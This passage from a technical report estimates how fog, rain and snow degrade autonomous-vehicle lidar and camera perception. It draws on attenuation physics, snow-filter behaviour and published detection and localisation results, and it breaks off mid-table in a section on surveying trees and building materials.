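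The estimate also requires converting days of fog to hours. If each of the airport's 14 heavy-fog days has one to six hours of heavy fog, the total is 14 to 84 hours, or 0.2% to 1% of the year. Only the hourly reports can narrow that range. Data from recent decades are a better guide than older data, because a 2010 study cited in SFGate's *The future of SF's iconic fog appears hazy, scientists say* (2024) found that the region's fog had declined by a third since the 1950s.

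In Singapore, by contrast, the National Environment Agency's (2013) monthly averages for 1982 to 2012 add up to 168 thunderstorm days a year, with 19 each in April, May and November and only 5 in January. A single storm cloud lasts about an hour, according to NUSH Astro's *Weather Systems*. A coded forecast on METAR Central's *Singapore Changi Airport* gives visibility of 10 kilometres or more, dropping temporarily to 3 kilometres in a thunderstorm between 14:00 and 17:00 local time. Hourly reports can miss a downpour, so a count for Singapore should include the special reports that stations issue when conditions change between hours.

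Haze lasts longer. The Meteorological Service Singapore records that smoke from fires in Sumatra and Kalimantan covered the island on several days in September 2019. News coverage of haze usually quotes a pollution index, which is no substitute for a visibility measurement. The service also supplies climatological summaries for Changi airport, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore's *GEN 3.5 Meteorological Services* (2025).

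### Contrast and echo

Fog weakens a camera's view in two ways. Droplets scatter the object's light out of the line of sight, so that a share exp(−σd) survives a distance d, where σ (sigma) is the extinction coefficient of the air. They also scatter daylight into the line of sight. If L₀ is the brightness of the object seen close up and Lₕ the brightness of the horizon, the camera receives

L = L₀ · exp(−σd) + Lₕ · (1 − exp(−σd))

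Contrast is the difference between object and horizon divided by the horizon's brightness. Subtracting Lₕ from both sides and dividing by it gives Koschmieder's law, which dates from 1924:

C = C₀ · exp(−σd)

Visibility V is the distance at which a black object's contrast falls to 5%. This gives V = −ln(0.05)/σ, or about 3/σ, where σ is the extinction coefficient, so we can calculate σ directly from a weather station's visibility figure.

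The lidar's pulse crosses the fog twice, so by the range equation a fraction exp(−2αR) of it remains. In fog, α at the laser's wavelength is close to σ, so this fraction is about the square of the fraction of contrast that remains in the camera image. If visibility is 200 metres and a car is 50 metres away, σ is 3/200, or 0.015 per metre. The car keeps exp(−0.75), or 47%, of its contrast, and its lidar echo falls to exp(−1.5), or 22%, of the clear-air value.

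| Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m | Lidar echo left at 50 m | Lidar range, bright target | Lidar range, dark target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 100% | 120 m | 50 m |
| 3,000 m | 95% | 90% | 108 m | 48 m |
| 1,000 m | 86% | 74% | 91 m | 44 m |
| 200 m | 47% | 22% | 54 m | 31 m |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% | 38 m | 24 m |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | 26 m | 18 m |

The two clear-air ranges are the specifications of a Velodyne HDL-64, a lidar common in research, for targets that reflect 80% and 10% of the light. Each of the other ranges is the distance at which the echo, after both the 1/R² loss and the fog, is as strong as it is at the clear-air limit.

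Measurements support the last row. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, placed four lidars in a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand that holds fog at a set density, and moved a target reflecting 90% of the light away from them. When visibility was below 40 metres, all four lost the target well before 25 metres. The formula gives 22 metres at a visibility of 40 metres. The targets got wet and reflected light towards the sensor slightly like mirrors, so the lidars might have lost a dry target sooner. The researchers also compared fog with small droplets, which forms over land on clear nights, with fog with larger droplets, which drifts in from elsewhere. The difference was small except at visibilities around 13 metres, so an estimate can leave out droplet size.

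The 47% and 22% are the shares of contrast and lidar echo that remain, not detection rates. A camera can often find a car at half its usual contrast. With 22% of the echo left, a lidar may still detect a bright number plate easily but miss a dark coat.

Koschmieder's law doesn't apply at night, because there is little daylight to scatter. A lamp of intensity I produces an illuminance of I · exp(−σd)/d² at the camera, and a strong lamp can remain visible beyond V. Unlit objects depend on the car's headlamps for light, which crosses the fog twice, like a laser pulse.

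### False points near the car

Backscatter comes mostly from droplets a few metres from the sensor. Closer droplets return more light because both the 1/R² term and the exponential decrease with distance. Very close to the housing, though, the laser beam and the receiver's field of view don't overlap. In Hahner and colleagues' model, they overlap fully within two metres. The echo from the fog therefore peaks just beyond that distance, and the false points form a ring or cloud around the car. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) calls this pattern a doughnut and attributes part of the loss of ground points to it, because the rays stop before they reach the road.

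The ring of false points is seldom complete. In a foggy scene that Hahner and colleagues examined, false points appeared only on the side of the road with open space behind a guardrail, not on the side with a hill. A solid object at moderate range returns a stronger echo than the fog does, but in open space the fog's echo is the only one. A waterfront road should therefore produce more false points than a street between buildings at the same visibility.

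Many lidars can report both the strongest and the last echo of each pulse. In the chamber, Bijelic and colleagues found that the last echoes matched the clear-weather scan better. Hahner and colleagues tried keeping only the points present in both sets, reasoning that any others must be noise. This filter raised one detector's score for cars in dense fog from 46.0 to 46.2, but it can't restore missing true points.

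### Why a longer wavelength gives little help

Fog droplets are typically several times larger than the wavelength of either common lidar laser, 905 or 1550 nanometres, and they block both about equally. Haze particles are much smaller and scatter the shorter wavelength more. Engineers express this with an exponent q:

α(λ) = σ · (λ / 550 nm)^(−q)

*Distributed Laser Charging* (2018), a paper on sending power by laser, lists q as 0 for visibility under 500 metres, 0.16V + 0.34 for haze between 1 and 6 kilometres (with V in kilometres), and 1.3 in clearer air. At a visibility of 3 kilometres, q is 0.82, and attenuation is 36% lower at 1550 nanometres than at 905. But an object 100 metres away keeps 88% of its echo at 905 nanometres, so the longer wavelength only raises that to 92%. In fog with visibility under 500 metres, where much more of the echo is lost, the longer wavelength has no advantage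 because q is 0.

The sources disagree about which wavelength does better in practice. *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* credits 1550-nanometre models with better visibility in heavy fog because of their stronger pulses. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* cites comparisons in which 905-nanometre models reached 60% farther than 1550-nanometre ones in fog and twice as far in rain of 25 millimetres an hour. It also notes that water absorbs over 100 times more energy at 1550 nanometres. Both could be right about the particular sensors compared. But even a large power advantage adds little range when visibility is poor. Ten times the power would extend the bright-target range from 120 to about 380 metres in clear air, but only from 26 to 38 metres when visibility is 50 metres.

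*Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) found that in heavy rain on real roads, a 905-nanometre lidar picked up scattered noise points from drops and splashes, while a 1550-nanometre lidar returned fewer and weaker points overall, with clusters of noise close to the car. A team that changes lidars when it moves to a rainy city can't assume that its old noise filter will work.

### Wet roads and wet cars

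At a visibility of 3 kilometres, as in the Changi forecast, the air removes only about a tenth of the echo from a car 50 metres away. This figure is rough, because WMO warns that visibility predicts attenuation less reliably in rain than in fog. Still, it suggests that much of the effect of ordinary rain occurs at surfaces rather than in the air.

The beam from a lidar two metres above the road strikes the asphalt 30 metres ahead at an angle of less than 4°. Dry asphalt is rough and scatters some of the light back to the sensor. A film of water smooths the surface, so most of the light reflects forward, away from the sensor. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) models this with the standard equations for refraction and reflection at a thin layer of water, and identifies wetness as the main cause of missing road points in its real recordings. *Robo3D* (2023), a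 benchmark of simulated sensor problems, uses the same model and deletes a road point when its weakened echo falls below the noise floor.

Some of the light that glances off the road hits another object and returns by the same route. The lidar calculates the point's position as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so it places the point underground. In *All Weather Perception* (2016), a test vehicle's software fitted its ground surface to such points and placed the road too low. Wet objects also returned fewer points than dry ones.

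A wet road reflects lamps, signals and cars upside down in the camera image, and a brake light appears as a long red streak. Drops on the lens can be worse. *All Weather Perception* reports that its lidar could work through a wet cover, but its camera's detector could no longer recognise pedestrians and cars through a wet lens. The design of the housing and wipers therefore affects how well an estimate of rain's effect on one vehicle applies to another.

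Roads stay wet after the rain stops, sometimes for hours on a cool, shaded street. Hours of rainfall therefore understate exposure to wet roads, and airport visibility measurements don't capture most of it.

### From dry cities to rainy Kirkland

Weather appears to account for almost all of the regional difference in one well-documented transfer. The driverless taxi company Waymo recorded its Open Dataset mainly in California and Arizona, and 99.4% of its frames are dry. It recorded a smaller set in Kirkland, a Seattle suburb, and 98% of those frames are rainy. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *SPG*, trained a lidar detector called PointPillars on the first set and tested it on both. A detection counted if its three-dimensional box had an IoU of at least 0.7 with the true one.

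| Test data | Rainy frames | Missing points per frame | Points per vehicle | Vehicle average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source cities | 0.5% | 23,000 | 306 | 56.5 |
| Kirkland, dry | 0% | 25,100 | 304 | 56.0 |
| Kirkland, rainy | 100% | 42,800 | 222 | 34.7 |

The move to Kirkland lowered the detection score by 0.6 points in dry weather and 21.8 in rain. Vehicles in the two places were about the same size, which ruled out size differences, another common cause of such drops. Rain nearly doubled the number of missing lidar points, and vehicles received 27% fewer points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to raindrops changing the surfaces of objects. They also plotted lidar points per vehicle against distance, and the curves grouped by weather rather than by place.

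The dry row is weak evidence because only 2% of Kirkland frames are dry, about 400 frames or roughly two twenty-second recordings. A score from so few scenes could be several points off. The matching point counts make rain the most likely explanation, but they don't prove that a dry Kirkland would be as easy as Phoenix.

The loss grew with distance, as the range equation predicts. In the main experiment, the score fell from 57.3 on the source data to 34.7 in rainy Kirkland. The relative drop was 25% within 30 metres, 54% between 30 and 50 metres, and 73% beyond 50 metres. Pedestrian scores fell more than vehicle scores, from 55.2 to 20.7 with PointPillars and from 65.3 to 24.5 with PV-RCNN, a stronger detector. Both are relative drops of about 63%, but there is no dry Kirkland score for pedestrians to show how much of the drop was due to rain.

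Xu and colleagues' method, Semantic Point Generation, fills in missing parts of objects before detection. It divides space into small boxes, predicts which ones lie inside a vehicle or pedestrian, and adds as many as 8,000 artificial points there, each with a confidence value. During training, it hides the points in 25% of the occupied boxes and learns to predict what was there. It also learns to extend objects into neighbouring empty boxes. Training uses only source-city data.

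The repair raised PointPillars' vehicle score in rainy Kirkland from 34.7 to 41.6. Deleting 17% of the training points at random, to match the average loss in rain, raised it by only 0.8, probably because rain removes points in irregular patches. But the repair also raised the source-city score from 57.3 to 62.4, so it mostly improved detection in general and narrowed the gap between the two places by less than two points. Replacing PointPillars with PV-RCNN helped far more, giving a vehicle score of 55.2 in Kirkland without the repair.

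That fits the results published a few months earlier in *Pseudo-labeling for Scalable 3D Object Detection* (2021). Accuracy was much lower in Kirkland than in the source cities, but across many models, source-city accuracy predicted Kirkland accuracy almost perfectly. Models trained partly on labels generated by another model did slightly better in Kirkland than their source-city accuracy predicted. *Sparse2Dense* (2022) later used Kirkland to test a network that learns to reconstruct the features of a denser point cloud, again without retraining. The evaluation covered 20 sequences with 3,933 frames, less than seven minutes of driving, which is little data for estimating a general "rain penalty".

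### Detectors in real fog

Real fog is hard to record. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019, and labelled about 1,000 frames each of light and dense fog. Annotators classed fog as light when visibility was below 1 kilometre and dense when it was below 100 metres. The team trained detectors only on clear-weather data and scored them on detecting cars.

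| Sensors | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 |
| Camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| All, simple fusion | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 |
| All, adaptive fusion | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

The camera's score rose slightly in fog, although fog can't improve its view. Bijelic and colleagues attribute the rise to simpler scenes, with fewer cars and fewer of them hidden behind others. The easier traffic may have masked some loss of camera accuracy and made the lidar's loss look smaller in the table than it really was.

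Hahner and colleagues used the same recordings to test whether training on simulated fog helps a detector in real fog. They added fog to clear-weather training scans, with visibility ranging from 600 metres down to 50. PV-RCNN, trained without fog, scored 77.1 on cars in clear weather, 70.2 in light fog and 46.0 in dense fog. Training with simulated fog raised the dense-fog score to 47.4, which recovered less than a twentieth of the loss from clear weather. PointPillars gained more, from 35.2 to 39.1, and clear-weather scores barely changed. The method takes little effort, but training can't restore echoes that never returned to the sensor.

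### Radar and fusion

Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, far larger than fog droplets, so it passes through fog with little loss, but it captures little detail. The radar in the northern European tests could separate directions only to about 1°, and it found few cars on its own. Newer "4D" radars also measure height.

Combining sensors does not protect against bad weather if the network has learned to rely on all of them equally. In dense fog, the simple fusion of camera, lidar, radar and a gated camera (one that times its exposure to its own laser flash) scored nine points below the ordinary camera alone. The adaptive version estimates how much information each sensor provides in each part of the scene and weights it accordingly. It learned to do this from clear-weather data that included camera images degraded by darkness.

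*Weather-Conditioned Branch Routing for Robust LiDAR-Radar 3D Object Detection* (2026) adjusts how it combines lidar and radar according to the weather. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) reviews methods for cleaning lidar data and training more robust detectors. It concludes that they often help little once fog or snow has badly degraded the scan, and gives this as the reason to add radar. *RAF* (2026) fuses camera, lidar and 4D radar, and notes that earlier methods ignored weather that blocks only part of a camera's view, such as water on one side of the lens. In a city like Singapore, this partial blockage may matter more than fog.

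### Severe synthetic fog and a city's ordinary fog

Benchmarks often report results for simulated fog at its highest severity. In Hahner and colleagues' simulator, the heaviest setting corresponds to a visibility of 50 metres. San Francisco airport's "heavy fog" begins at a visibility of 400 metres, which the northern European annotators would have called light. Fog with 400-metre visibility leaves 47% of the lidar echo from a car 50 metres away, while fog with 50-metre visibility leaves 0.25%. Because the loss is exponential, results from the simulator's heaviest setting cannot be scaled down to 400-metre fog.

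Thick fog is also rare. Bijelic and colleagues cite a figure of 0.01% of typical driving in North America. As a hypothetical example, suppose a city has light fog for 1% of driving time and dense fog for 0.1%. PV-RCNN lost 6.9 points in real light fog and 31 in real dense fog, so fog would lower its average score there by about 0.1 points. Results from the rain and synthetic-fog tests on nuScenes, and from ACDC, a set of labelled street images in adverse conditions, should also be weighted by how often those conditions occur.

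Simulated fog is more useful for finding the visibility at which a car should slow down or stop. A car at 50 kilometres an hour that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road needs about 31 metres to stop. The Velodyne can detect a dark target up to that distance when visibility is 200 metres. A team that relied on this lidar alone would simulate visibilities around 200 metres in small steps, and look up how many hours a year visibility in the new city is below that level.

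## Estimating the effect of snow

Snow in the air, on the ground and on the sensors each needs its own estimate, because any one can occur without the others. The first flurry of winter falls on bare asphalt. The morning after a storm, the air may be clear over a white street, and a lorry can throw slush onto a camera days after the snow stopped falling.

The hourly airport reports used for fog also show how many hours of snowfall a city gets. US observers call snowfall light when visibility is above half a mile (about 800 metres), heavy when it is a quarter of a mile (400 metres) or less, and moderate in between. Many stations also record the depth of lying snow once a day. They measure it on undisturbed ground, so an engineer also has to find out how quickly the city ploughs and salts its streets. Weather records don't cover snow on the sensors, which depends mostly on the car.

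### A white street in the camera image

Snow reflects most of the light that reaches it, while dry asphalt reflects roughly a tenth. In *Spectral reflectance behavior of different boreal snow types*, Hannula and Pulliainen (2019) cut undisturbed samples from the snowpack in northern Finland and lit them in a dark laboratory from an angle matching a sun 35° above the horizon. They measured reflectances from 0.63 to 0.97 in visible and near-infrared bands. In green light, the reflectance fell by 9% when dry snow became wet, and by a further 10% when forest litter lay on top. City snow can be even darker because it contains soot and sand.

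If fresh snow reflects 90% of the light, an automatic exposure that keeps the ground equally bright in the image must be nine times shorter than on asphalt. A dark car then produces a much weaker signal on the sensor, although light reflected from the snow partly compensates. A camera with the 45:1 range that Nayar gives for digital video, exposed so that sunlit snow stays just below saturation, can record surfaces in the same sunlight that reflect as little as 2%. In a shadow that cuts the light tenfold, it records only surfaces that reflect more than 20%, so it misses a pedestrian in a dark coat.

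Cloud softens the shadows but produces what skiers call flat light. Two surfaces with the same reflectance look different only if they receive different amounts of light. Under an evenly bright sky, the upright face of a kerb is lit by half the sky and by light reflected from the ground, so it receives (1 + ρ)/2 times as much light as the level road, where ρ is the reflectance of the ground. That is 55% as much light on asphalt and 95% on snow. A snow-covered kerb therefore differs in brightness from a snow-covered road by 5%, the contrast that defines the limit of visibility in fog. Real cloud is brighter overhead, which raises the difference to around 15%. Under Boston's December noon sun, a kerb facing the sun gets more than twice as much direct light as the road and stands out clearly.

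Fresh snow also hides the cracks, patches and stains that software matches from one image to the next to estimate distance or motion. Lane markings under snow, like those in a saturated area, are missing from the image, so a network can only infer the lane from other evidence, such as wheel ruts, parked cars or a map.

Few studies have measured how much snow reduces the accuracy of camera-based perception. *CF-YOLO* (2022) introduced 2,100 real snowy images, mostly of towns and traffic, and graded them into four levels by how much snow covers the objects. The grading is useful for studying half-buried cars, but not the effects of exposure or flat light, and the collection has no clear scenes for comparison. The ACDC street images allow a closer comparison.

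### The reflectance of snow at the laser's wavelength

A lidar at 905 nanometres works close to the near-infrared bands in the Finnish measurements, where snow is still bright. Ice absorbs light much more strongly at longer wavelengths, and near 1550 nanometres snow typically reflects about a tenth of the light or less. *Lidar measurement of snow depth* (Deems, Painter and Finnegan, 2013) reports a survey in which this low reflectance limited a ground-based 1550-nanometre scanner to an effective range of about 100 metres, whereas scanners of this type often reached 400 to 1,000 metres.

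The effect on seeing a road is smaller, because of the angle. From a lidar at height h, the beam meets the road at a glancing angle whose sine is h/R. Including this factor in the range equation gives, in clear air,

P ∝ ρ · h / R³

so the greatest distance at which the lidar detects the road goes as the cube root of ρ. Suppose asphalt reflects 15% at both wavelengths, and snow reflects 80% at 905 nanometres and 8% at 1550. Snow cover then extends the visible road by 75% for the 905-nanometre lidar and shortens it by 19% for the other.

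A 905-nanometre lidar should therefore detect a snow-covered road more easily than a dry one, and far more easily than a wet one. But its points lie on top of the snow, so they don't show the paint or a shallow kerb beneath. At 1550 nanometres, a coat of snow that cuts a white van's reflectance from 80% to 8% reduces the range at which the lidar can detect it by about two-thirds, because upright surfaces follow the √ρ rule. Safety rules allow stronger pulses at 1550 nanometres, which offset some of this loss. For a snowy city, the manufacturer's figure for a 10% target is a better guide to a 1550-nanometre lidar's range than the figure for a bright target.

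### Flakes close to the lidar

*LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, by the group that built the fog simulator, models each flake as a small opaque ball that reflects part of the beam and lets the rest continue. The simulated lidar records the strongest echo. A beam that misses every flake keeps its full strength, whereas fog weakens all beams that travel the same distance by about the same amount.

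A flake is usually smaller than the beam, and it fills a shrinking share of the beam as the beam widens. If D is the flake's diameter, ρₛ its reflectance and Θ the angle at which the beam spreads, its echo is

P ∝ ρₛ · (D / ΘR)² / R²

which falls with the fourth power of distance. The simulation sets ρₛ to 0.9 and Θ to 0.003 radians. If the weakest echo that counts is the one a Velodyne gets from a dark target 50 metres away, a 1-millimetre flake produces a false point only within about 7 metres, and a 5-millimetre flake within about 16. Clutter from falling snow therefore gathers around the car.

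Snow also weakens the echoes from distant objects. A longer beam passes more flakes, each of which takes some of the light, until the remaining echo is too weak to detect. Because the simulated pulse lasts 10 nanoseconds, the echo from a flake within about 3 metres of a car can also merge with the car's echo, so that the lidar can't separate the two.

### A snow filter, step by step

Many teams try to delete the flakes before detection. A common filter, dynamic radius outlier removal (DROR), published in 2018, relies on flakes being scattered while points on a solid surface lie close together. For each point, it multiplies the distance from the lidar by the angle between neighbouring beams to estimate the gap between points on a surface at that distance. It then multiplies this gap by a safety factor to get a search radius, with a fixed minimum near the car, and deletes the point if too few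 other points lie within that radius.

Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.17° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, and the filter uses a safety factor of 3 and a minimum of three neighbours. For a flake 8 metres away, the search radius is 7 centimetres, which seldom contains three other flakes, so the filter usually removes the flake. A typical point on a signpost 10 centimetres wide at 10 metres has six to eight neighbours, so the filter keeps it. At 60 metres, the beams are 18 centimetres apart horizontally, so each row hits the post at most once. The search radius of 53 centimetres then contains only one point above and one below, so the filter deletes the post.

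In *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, DROR lowered the heavy-snow detection scores of all seven detectors tested, including PV-RCNN's from 39.7 to 38.6. It did more harm in clear weather, when there were no flakes to remove, lowering PV-RCNN's score from 45.4 to 41.4. The relative loss in clear weather was 6% within 30 metres and 10% beyond 50 metres.

*DSOR* (Kurup and Bos, 2021) introduced a filter that finds more snow than the best earlier filter and runs 28% faster. A filter that finds more snow can still remove real points, though. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) added a second test, so a point counts as snow only if it is both isolated and dim. This filter will probably keep an isolated reflective sign but still remove a distant dark coat. It raised average precision by 6.7% on the paper's own severe recordings and made almost no difference on milder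 ones. *LIORNet* (2026), a filter that learns without hand-made labels, corrects false snow labels using the lidar's height and the theoretical limit on how far away it can sense snow. The R⁴ calculation above gives a similar limit.

Filtering also doesn't turn a snowy recording into a clear one. In *How Hard is Snow?*, Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on snowy scans cleaned with DROR and tested it in clear weather. It scored 66.8, compared with 69.2 after training on the unfiltered snowy scans and 73.5 after training on real clear scans. The filter can't restore what the flakes hid, and it doesn't remove snow that has settled.

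### Snow on the sensor

*Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) mentions snow building up on the sensors' optics but gives no measurement of its effect. The range equation gives a rough estimate for lidar. If a film of slush or ice lets through a fraction t of the light, the pulse crosses it twice and keeps t² of its energy, so the clear-air range is multiplied by t. A film that lets through 70% of the light therefore reduces the range by 30%. An opaque clump blocks the lidar completely in that direction, however strong the laser.

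Snow's effect on the sensors depends partly on the car's design, including its heaters and washers, as with rain on the lens. A team can measure the effect on its own cars by logging what share of each sensor's view is blocked, and for how long, during a winter of test drives.

### Datasets from snowy roads

The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC) contains 7,000 labelled lidar frames from Waterloo, Ontario, with pictures from eight cameras. About three-quarters of its sequences show snow-covered roads, and the rest show bare ones. The Winter Adverse Driving Dataset (WADS), which Kurup and Bos introduced with their filter, was recorded in Michigan's Upper Peninsula in weather bad enough to change how an experienced driver drives. *LiSnowNet* (2022) counts 1,828 labelled scans in it, with separate labels for falling and accumulated snow.

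*Boreas* (2022) instead repeated one route for a year, recording over 350 kilometres with a camera, a lidar and a radar. That design suits questions about maps and position. According to *UniMix* (2024), SemanticSTF adds a class label to each lidar point in the northern European recordings that Bijelic and colleagues made for their fog tests.

### Detection scores in falling snow

*LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* trained its detectors on clear frames from those northern European recordings and tested them in real snow. Snowfall counted as heavy if DROR would delete at least 80 points from a box 10 metres long in front of the car, and as light if it would delete 10 to 79. PV-RCNN scored 45.4 on cars in clear weather, 41.1 in light snow and 39.7 in heavy snow. Across the seven detectors, the average loss was 3.9 points in light snow and 5.9 in heavy snow. As in rain,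 the relative loss grew with distance. For PV-RCNN in heavy snow, it was 10% within 30 metres, 15% from 30 to 50 metres and 24% beyond that. Adding simulated snow and wet ground to the training data raised PV-RCNN's heavy-snow score to 41.8, recovering over a third of the loss from clear weather.

These clear and snowy frames came from different streets. Tang and colleagues came closer to changing only the weather. For each of 74 snowy CADC sequences, they searched more than 400 clear recordings, made by the same car in the same period, for one on the same road. They found close matches for 53 sequences. For the other 21, they chose recordings with a similar setting, such as another car park, or similar road users. They then trained one VoxelNeXt detector on the snowy sequences and another on the clear ones, and tested each on both.

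| Training data | Score in clear weather | Score in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 73.5 | 64.2 |
| Snowy | 69.2 | 67.4 |

The clear-trained detector lost 9.4 points in snow, and training on snow recovered 3.2 of them, so only about a third of the drop comes from unfamiliarity. The other 6.1 points remain even after training on the same winter, either because snow removes information or because the snowy test scenes were harder in other ways. When Tang and colleagues also used machine-made labels for the unlabelled frames, the clear-trained detector's drop shrank to 6.6 points. A training set of half clear and half snowy frames came close to the best score in both conditions.

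The clear recordings were also made in winter and may include snow on verges and roofs. The 9.4 points therefore reflect the effect of snowfall and fresh snow more than the full change from a summer street to a snow-covered one.

Measured losses are larger when researchers compare unmatched datasets. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) used CADC to test detectors trained on two clear-weather datasets. Its four scores for cars ranged from 6.8 to 18.4 after training on KITTI, recorded in Germany, from 5.9 to 16.4 after training on nuScenes, and from 47.9 to 56.9 after training on CADC itself. Changes of city, car and lidar, rather than snow, probably explain most of this gap of about 40 points. In the paired test, the equivalent difference between clear-trained and snow-trained detectors was 3.2 points, less than a tenth as large, although the detectors and scoring were different.

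### When scores rise with snowfall

Yang and Bos labelled 30,104 cars in WADS recordings and ran five detectors trained on clear-weather KITTI data. When they sorted the frames by the number of snow points, from 764 to 19,386 per scan, average precision rose with snowfall for all five detectors. It also rose on CADC, where they first retrained the detectors. The trend remained after they filtered out the snow points.

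In WADS, cars had more lidar points on them in heavier snow, with a correlation of 0.82 between snowfall and points per car, although the cars were not significantly closer. Yang and Bos attribute this to snow on the cars, citing their own measurements of clean and snow-covered vehicles. A layer of snow makes a car bigger. It also covers the glossy paint, which reflects a slanting beam away, with a matte surface that sends some of the beam back. Flakes merging with the car's echo could add more points.

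The physical explanation is plausible because snow reflects strongly at these lidars' wavelengths, but it is less convincing as the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues compared the number of points per car in CADC and in their matched clear recordings, and the two distributions were almost identical. If snow on cars added many points, the snowy recordings should have had more, unless falling flakes removed about as many. Yang and Bos sorted frames from different streets, so the heaviest snow may have fallen on streets where cars were easier to scan. They also correlated averages for groups of frames, and such correlations tend to look stronger than correlations across individual cars.

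The result shows that a score broken down only by "light" and "heavy" snow can mislead, and that scores should also be broken down by points per car. It isn't a reason to expect a detector to improve in a blizzard.

### Banks, buried outlines and ruts

If snow does enlarge parked cars, it changes the correct box around each one, which is a geometric shift. Snowbanks are a clearer case of such a shift. In *Boreas Road Trip*, Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) extended the Boreas recordings to nine routes and noticed that their lidar localisation had become worse on a suburban one. The method builds a map from one drive and locates the car on later drives by fitting each new scan to the map. Half the later drives came after a snowstorm that left large banks along the road.

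| Map recorded | Later drive | Vertical error (m) | Sideways error (m) | Roll error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.016° |
| Clear | Snowbanks | 0.189 | 0.025 | 0.153° |
| Snowbanks | Clear | 0.171 | 0.022 | 0.205° |
| Snowbanks | Snowbanks | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.051° |

The algorithm fitted the tops of the banks to the ground in the map, which shifted the estimated position vertically. Most of the error disappeared when conditions matched those in the map, so the main cause was the mismatch rather than the banks themselves. A sideways error of 2.5 centimetres won't take a car out of its lane, but a vertical error of 19 centimetres is more than the height of many kerbs and could affect software that uses the map to classify lidar points as road or obstacles.

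Taller banks can make the method fail. In *One year in a forest* (2026), a robot used lidar to repeat a route it had learned 113 days earlier, and its localisation failed in a ploughed area with banks up to 3 metres high. The robot also moved differently on snow than its controller predicted, which gave the localisation a poor starting guess. Even perfect sensors would not remove that error, because it comes from the ground under the wheels.

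Lying snow also changes the right path. Drivers follow the wheel tracks of earlier cars, as *Tracking the Invisible* (2026) notes, and new tracks shift the centres and widths of lanes away from the mapped ones. The paper uses thermal and colour images to find the tracks. This behavioural shift can distort a planner's score. If the tracks run half a metre to the left of the painted lane, a planner that followed the hidden lane perfectly would have an L2 error of half a metre, because the human driver followed the tracks.

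A loss measured on snowy roads is a loss from appearance only if the test held the shape of the road and the behaviour of traffic fixed. Tests with falling snow over a bare road come closest to meeting this condition. Results from ploughed or rutted streets combine the effects of appearance, road shape and traffic behaviour. The combined loss could be smaller than the loss from appearance alone, since larger and more matte cars may be easier to detect. An estimate should report bare and snow-covered roads separately and note whether there were snowbanks.

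### Is snow the hardest appearance factor?

The measured losses in lidar car detection don't support this. No public test uses the US grades of light, moderate and heavy snow. The nearest equivalents are the two northern European groups and CADC. Tang and colleagues describe the snowfall in CADC as heavier than in the European recordings. The table lists all three with the fog and rain results.

| Condition | Detector | Clear or source score | Score in the condition | Relative drop |
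|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow, northern Europe | PV-RCNN | 45.4 | 41.1 | 9% |
| Heavy snow, northern Europe | PV-RCNN | 45.4 | 39.7 | 12% |
| Snow, Waterloo | VoxelNeXt | 73.5 | 64.2 | 13% |
| Light fog, northern Europe | PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 70.2 | 9% |
| Dense fog, northern Europe | PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 46.0 | 40% |
| Rain, Kirkland | PointPillars | 57.3 | 34.7 | 39% |

The fog and snow scores come from the same recordings but use different scoring rules, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The threefold gap between heavy snow and dense fog is probably real, and visibility helps to explain it. The fog formula, which is only approximate for snow, gives a lidar echo from a car 50 metres away that is about nine times as strong at the 400-metre visibility limit for heavy snow as at the 100-metre limit for dense fog.

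The conditions rank differently when the task is to label every lidar point. *Towards Explicit Geometry-Reflectance Collaboration for Generalized LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather* (2025) reports that a network trained on clear German recordings and tested on SemanticSTF had an average IoU over all classes of 29.5 in dense fog, 28.4 in rain, 26.0 in light fog and 21.4 in snow. The reference network, trained on SemanticSTF, scored 53.7 in snow and 51.9 in dense fog. Snow was therefore the worst condition only for the network trained on clear recordings. This is consistent with the effect of lying snow, which covers pavement, grass and kerbs but leaves plenty of lidar points to learn from. However, the network trained on clear recordings also did better in dense fog than in light fog, which the physics can't explain, so differences between the scenes must account for some of the ranking.

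Snow can still reduce detection more than fog over a year because it is more common. Suppose that snow falls during 6% of a city's winter driving hours. The 9.4-point loss from Waterloo would then lower the winter average by about 0.6 points, compared with 0.1 for the invented foggy city earlier. Snow might lie on the streets for 40% of the same hours, but none of these tests measures the detection loss on snow-covered streets in clear air. CADC's bare-road sequences would allow a first estimate, but there are few of them and they were recorded on different streets. It would be better to drive one route before a storm, on the first clear day after it, and again once the ploughs have built snowbanks.

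## Checking trees, ground and building materials

Trees, soil and walls are in view on every drive, so even a small loss in performance from them would affect driving all year. An engineer can survey them from a desk before sending a car. Predicting the loss from that survey is harder, because there is less evidence than for night, fog or snow. Most studies of changing seasons test localisation, and few measure detection or planning. Public data seem to lack detection scores for the same streets with and without leaves in matched light, as well as counts of false lidar points per kilometre of glass frontage.

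### What to survey

| Feature | Data | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Canopy over the road | Satellite greenness, street-level panoramas | Dappled shadow, hidden signals |
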